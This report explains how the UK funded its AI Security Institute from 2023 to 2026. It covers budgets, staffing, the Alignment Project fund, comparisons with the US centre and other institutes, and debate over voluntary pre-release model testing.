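There is no documented case of a contractor opposing a shift of public money to AI safety or evaluation. In their August letter, the members of Congress only asked whether defence companies had helped to choose which weapons the testing office would stop overseeing, and their question concerned weapons testing in general. BloombergQuint predicted that industry would lobby heavily against the Army's cuts in 2019, but those cuts paid for new weapons.

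One likely reason is that nobody has asked a large contractor to give up much. CAISSI's whole yearly budget would be a negligible sum for a company that builds fighter aircraft. A proposal to take $1 billion a year from a missile programme for AI testing might meet much more resistance.

The companies that sell AI to the Pentagon have a more direct interest, since a strict test could delay their own products. Some of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, publicly support outside evaluation. But supporting evaluation in general is much easier for a company than accepting a failed test of a system it has already sold. A company that wanted weaker testing might not need to lobby against a budget. It could encourage the Pentagon to buy through the fast-track route, where the testing office sees only a small part of what the services are buying.

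## How the United Kingdom funded a testing institute

Britain avoided most of these disputes because it set up an AI testing institute without publicly taking money from an established programme. UK AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), so ministers could create it without a new law. DSIT agrees its budget with the Treasury, and Parliament then approves it in large blocks, almost always as proposed. A technology secretary who wants more money for AI tests mainly has to persuade the Treasury or find the money elsewhere in a research budget of more than £14 billion a year.

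### The first £100 million

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce, named after the large general-purpose models behind products like ChatGPT. According to the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, the money would go toward infrastructure for such models and buying AI for public services. Testing was not the taskforce's main job, and its first pilots, due within six months, would be in public services.

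In June the government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead the taskforce. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* mentions the same £100 million, but now puts safety research first. IBTimes UK's *UK Government Announces Major Initiatives in Artificial Intelligence Policy* reports that the government then renamed the body the Frontier AI Taskforce to reflect its role in assessing risks. In November it became the AI Safety Institute.

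The £100 million was new money for the taskforce, on top of about £900 million the government had already announced for computing. But within seven months the taskforce's main purpose had shifted from helping Britain build and buy AI to finding out whether AI was dangerous. This shift was also a reallocation, and probably an easy one, because the taskforce was only weeks old when its purpose began to change and had few staff, suppliers or local supporters who would lose from it.

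### Why it could spend quickly

The taskforce reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The government modelled it on the taskforce that had bought Britain's Covid-19 vaccines, and promised it the same "agility and delegated authority". Delegated authority lets a team approve spending up to an agreed limit without waiting for several layers of officials. For example, the team could sign a £500,000 contract with a biology laboratory itself.

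The institute has kept its link to the prime minister's office. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advised the prime minister on AI. In September 2026 she became the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

Pay was another obstacle, as it is for the US centre. The institute added a technical allowance to normal civil-service pay. It has advertised salaries of up to about £145,000 for senior researchers, more than half of it from the allowance. That is still far below what leading developers pay, but it helped the institute recruit from them. Leung had worked at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, had worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

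The institute also got computing power that it did not have to buy. In *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the UK government promised it priority access to the AI Research Resource, a £300 million network that includes supercomputers in Bristol and Cambridge. The institute's budget therefore understates what the government spends on its work. Other British scientists presumably have to wait when the institute's jobs go first. Public supercomputers are most useful for research on models whose weights are available. To test an unreleased commercial model, the institute usually needs the developer to run it.

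The institute also saved time because it had few legal duties. A regulator needs lawyers and case officers before it can consult on its rules, handle applications and defend its decisions in court. The institute could spend its first money on researchers and tests. The drawback is that it cannot make developers do anything.

### The new name in 2025

In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the organisation the AI Security Institute. He said its work "won't change", but his department said the institute would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle also created a team to study criminal misuse of AI, including for fraud, cyberattacks, chemical weapons and child sexual abuse.

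When Sunak launched the institute, he wanted it to examine everything from bias and misinformation to the most extreme risks. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, was "deeply concerned" that ministers had explicitly removed bias from its remit. He said it was unclear who would now deal with such harms.

DSIT described the institute's £66 million for 2025/26 as "continued investment", so the criminal misuse team probably relied at least partly on existing money and staff. If so, the change moved resources from one kind of safety work to another without increasing the total. The institute has continued to work on topics other than crime. In July 2025 it launched a large fund for alignment research, and it has since published a study in *Science* of how AI models persuade people.

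### From £66 million a year to £60 million

The government announced the institute's next budget in a June 2025 spending review, which sets departments' budgets for several years. The institute would get £240 million of the £2 billion for the government's AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October, the government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs* listed the same £240 million.

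DSIT (2025) planned £240 million for the institute from April 2026 to March 2030 to "maintain current operations". That is £60 million a year, 9 percent less than the £66 million budget for 2025/26. If prices rise by 2 percent a year, the final £60 million will buy about a sixth less than the £66 million did. Mint's opinion column *AI oversight* lists both £240 million from the government and an annual budget of about £66 million. A reader could take these for separate funding, but the £240 million is the total of the annual budgets for the four years after 2025/26.

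The next increase came after the hacking incidents of summer 2026. On October 24, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised an additional £120 million. The Budget confirmed the amount a few days later, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*.

| Announcement | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | £100 million | New |
| June 2023 | £100 million | Repeated, with safety research now first |
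| For 2025/26 | £66 million | Renewal |
| June 2025 | £240 million over four years | Renewal at a lower yearly rate |
| October 2025 | £240 million | Repeated |
| July 2026 | £240 million | Repeated in DSIT's annual report |
| October 2026 | £120 million | New, on top of the £240 million |

Adding up every row would give about £1.1 billion, but the separate sums come to £526 million.

techUK's *Budget Bytes* describes the Budget's AI security funding as new money, in contrast to its quantum funding, which it says is repackaged. techUK is a trade association that had lobbied for a bigger institute, so it had a reason to welcome the announcement, but it was willing to criticise other parts of the package. If the government spreads the £120 million evenly over the three years from April 2027, the institute's budget will rise by two thirds, to £100 million a year. Spreading it over a longer period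 would mean a smaller rise.

### Compared with the US centre

In July 2026 Transformer reported that the British institute had almost six times the funding of its American counterpart and more than three times the staff. The official figures roughly support the funding claim. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converts £120 million to $161 million, and at that rate the institute's £66 million is about $89 million. Transformer put the US centre's resources for the year at $15 million, including half of a loan, which gives a ratio of 5.9. But the £66 million was for the financial year that ended in March. The £60 million for 2026/27 gives a ratio of 5.4, or about eight without the loan.

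The staff comparison is harder to check. DSIT (2026) says the institute had grown to over 100 technical staff by the end of March. If Transformer was also counting only technical staff, the US centre would have about 30, but if it was counting all staff, both organisations could be larger.

More money does not guarantee better tests, so the institute's output matters too. DSIT says the institute has tested more than 30 advanced models, and that Inspect, its free software for running evaluations, has become an international reference point. Transformer reported that OpenAI's model card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Mythos and Fable, which describe the models' tests and risks, both list several vulnerabilities that the British institute found and none that the US centre found.

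That is good evidence that the institute finds real faults, because developers have little reason to invent weaknesses in their own products. It is weaker evidence about the US centre, because developers choose what to include in these documents and some of the centre's work may be classified. The two organisations have also agreed to share research and testing, so a finding credited to one may be partly the other's work.

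The institute also seems to reach senior politicians more easily. In December 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that he relied on the institute's research. The institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February, with newer models, the doubling time had fallen below five months. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cites a commentator who thought it took both a letter from the institute's officials and a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions to get Burnham's full attention.

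### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute also raises money from others. Its Alignment Project pays outside researchers to work on making advanced AI reliable and controllable. The fund started in July 2025 with over £15 million and grew by £12 million in early 2026, according to the institute.

The first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the research institute CIFAR, and private and philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences. OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute joined in the second round. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. That is nearly half of the £12 million added and about a fifth of the whole fund.

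Two of the backers, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, get their money from DSIT, as the institute does, so their contributions are also British government money. The £27 million total is therefore more than the project has raised from companies, charities and other countries.

The AI Security Institute says the first round awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each. Grants typically range from £50,000 to £1 million, according to the UK government's *The Alignment Project*, and recipients can also get computing resources. If the institute had paid the £27 million itself, it would have used 45 percent of one year's £60 million.

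This arrangement gives developers less influence than their own fellowships do, because researchers apply to a fund run by a public body and backed by rival companies. Developers still have some influence. OpenAI can decline to contribute again if it dislikes the results, which would matter since the first round has already committed about as much as the fund had raised.

### Institutes elsewhere

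Other governments have given their organisations different combinations of funding and authority. The entries for the European Union, Canada and Japan are approximate and date from 2024 and 2025, so those three may have grown since.

| | Budget | Staff | Legal powers over developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | £60 million a year before the 2026 addition | Over 100 technical staff | None |
| US centre | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Less than a third of UK AISI's | None |
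| EU AI Office | Part of the European Commission's budget | More than 125 | Can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | | None |
| Japan AI Safety Institute | Part of a public technology agency's budget | About 30 | None |

The EU AI Office is the only regulator in the table. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide yearly revenue. For Anthropic, the maximum would be about $1 billion at its revenue rate in the first half of 2026. But many of the office's staff write guidance, negotiate codes of practice and support the European AI industry, so it may have fewer people testing models than the British institute. Canada's C$50 million gives its institute only about C$10 million a year, but Canada can still influence research abroad by contributing to joint funds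 like the Alignment Project.

### Access by permission

Developers can refuse to let the British institute test a model before release, but so far the main ones have agreed. In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called this early access "really, really unique" and said only Britain and the United States had it, according to ITPro's *Reports*. He was willing to consider compulsory testing if necessary. In October the government announced further plans, but Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute objected that they contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", as quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*.

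Voluntary access may also make the institute more cautious about what it publishes. Suppose its testers find that a filter against biological misuse fails in one in five attempts, and the developer wants to publish only that "some weaknesses were found and addressed". The testers could insist on the number, but they also want access to the developer's next model. There is no public evidence that the institute has softened a finding for this reason.

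A committee of MPs concluded in November 2026 that the institute's work depends on voluntary cooperation and on attracting talent, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. The committee wants a separate regulator that could require independent checks, pause risky training and block a release, while the institute supplies technical evidence. Separating these roles would let the institute's researchers keep working closely with developers without having to punish them. But the regulator would need people who understand frontier models, and the institute would be an obvious place to recruit them.

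### The next spending review and rival programmes

The UK government's *Spending Review 2025* (2025) sets capital budgets, which in Britain include most research spending, until 2029/30. The institute has no planned funding after March 2030, and the amounts before then are not guaranteed. DSIT calls its figures a guide and says it will move money between years, reallocate unspent money, and cut programmes that don't deliver the expected results.

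This flexibility could help the institute as well as hurt it. UK Research and Innovation, which funds most public research in Britain, is due to get £9.2 billion in 2026/27. If it underspent by half of one percent, the £46 million left over would cover three quarters of the institute's planned budget for the year. Ministers could move that money to the institute, or take money away from it, largely by themselves, whereas an American official would need Congress to tolerate a comparable move.

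The 2025 plans suggest that the institute was not a high priority. They gave it about 0.4 percent of DSIT's research budget for the four years. Of the nine organisations and programmes in DSIT's published plan, only the institute and Britain's contributions to EU programmes were due to receive less in 2029/30 than in 2025/26, and the EU figure falls largely for technical reasons. DSIT increased the capital budgets for life sciences by £241.7 million and for quantum technology by £223.5 million in 2026/27. Each increase was about four times the institute's whole budget.

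The 2026 Budget eased this pressure but also funded three bodies that will compete with the institute for some of the same specialists. It gave £100 million to an AI Biosecurity Lab, £70 million to a centre that looks for weaknesses in computer systems, and £40 million to a unit that will investigate AI agents that go out of control. The biosecurity lab will also receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.
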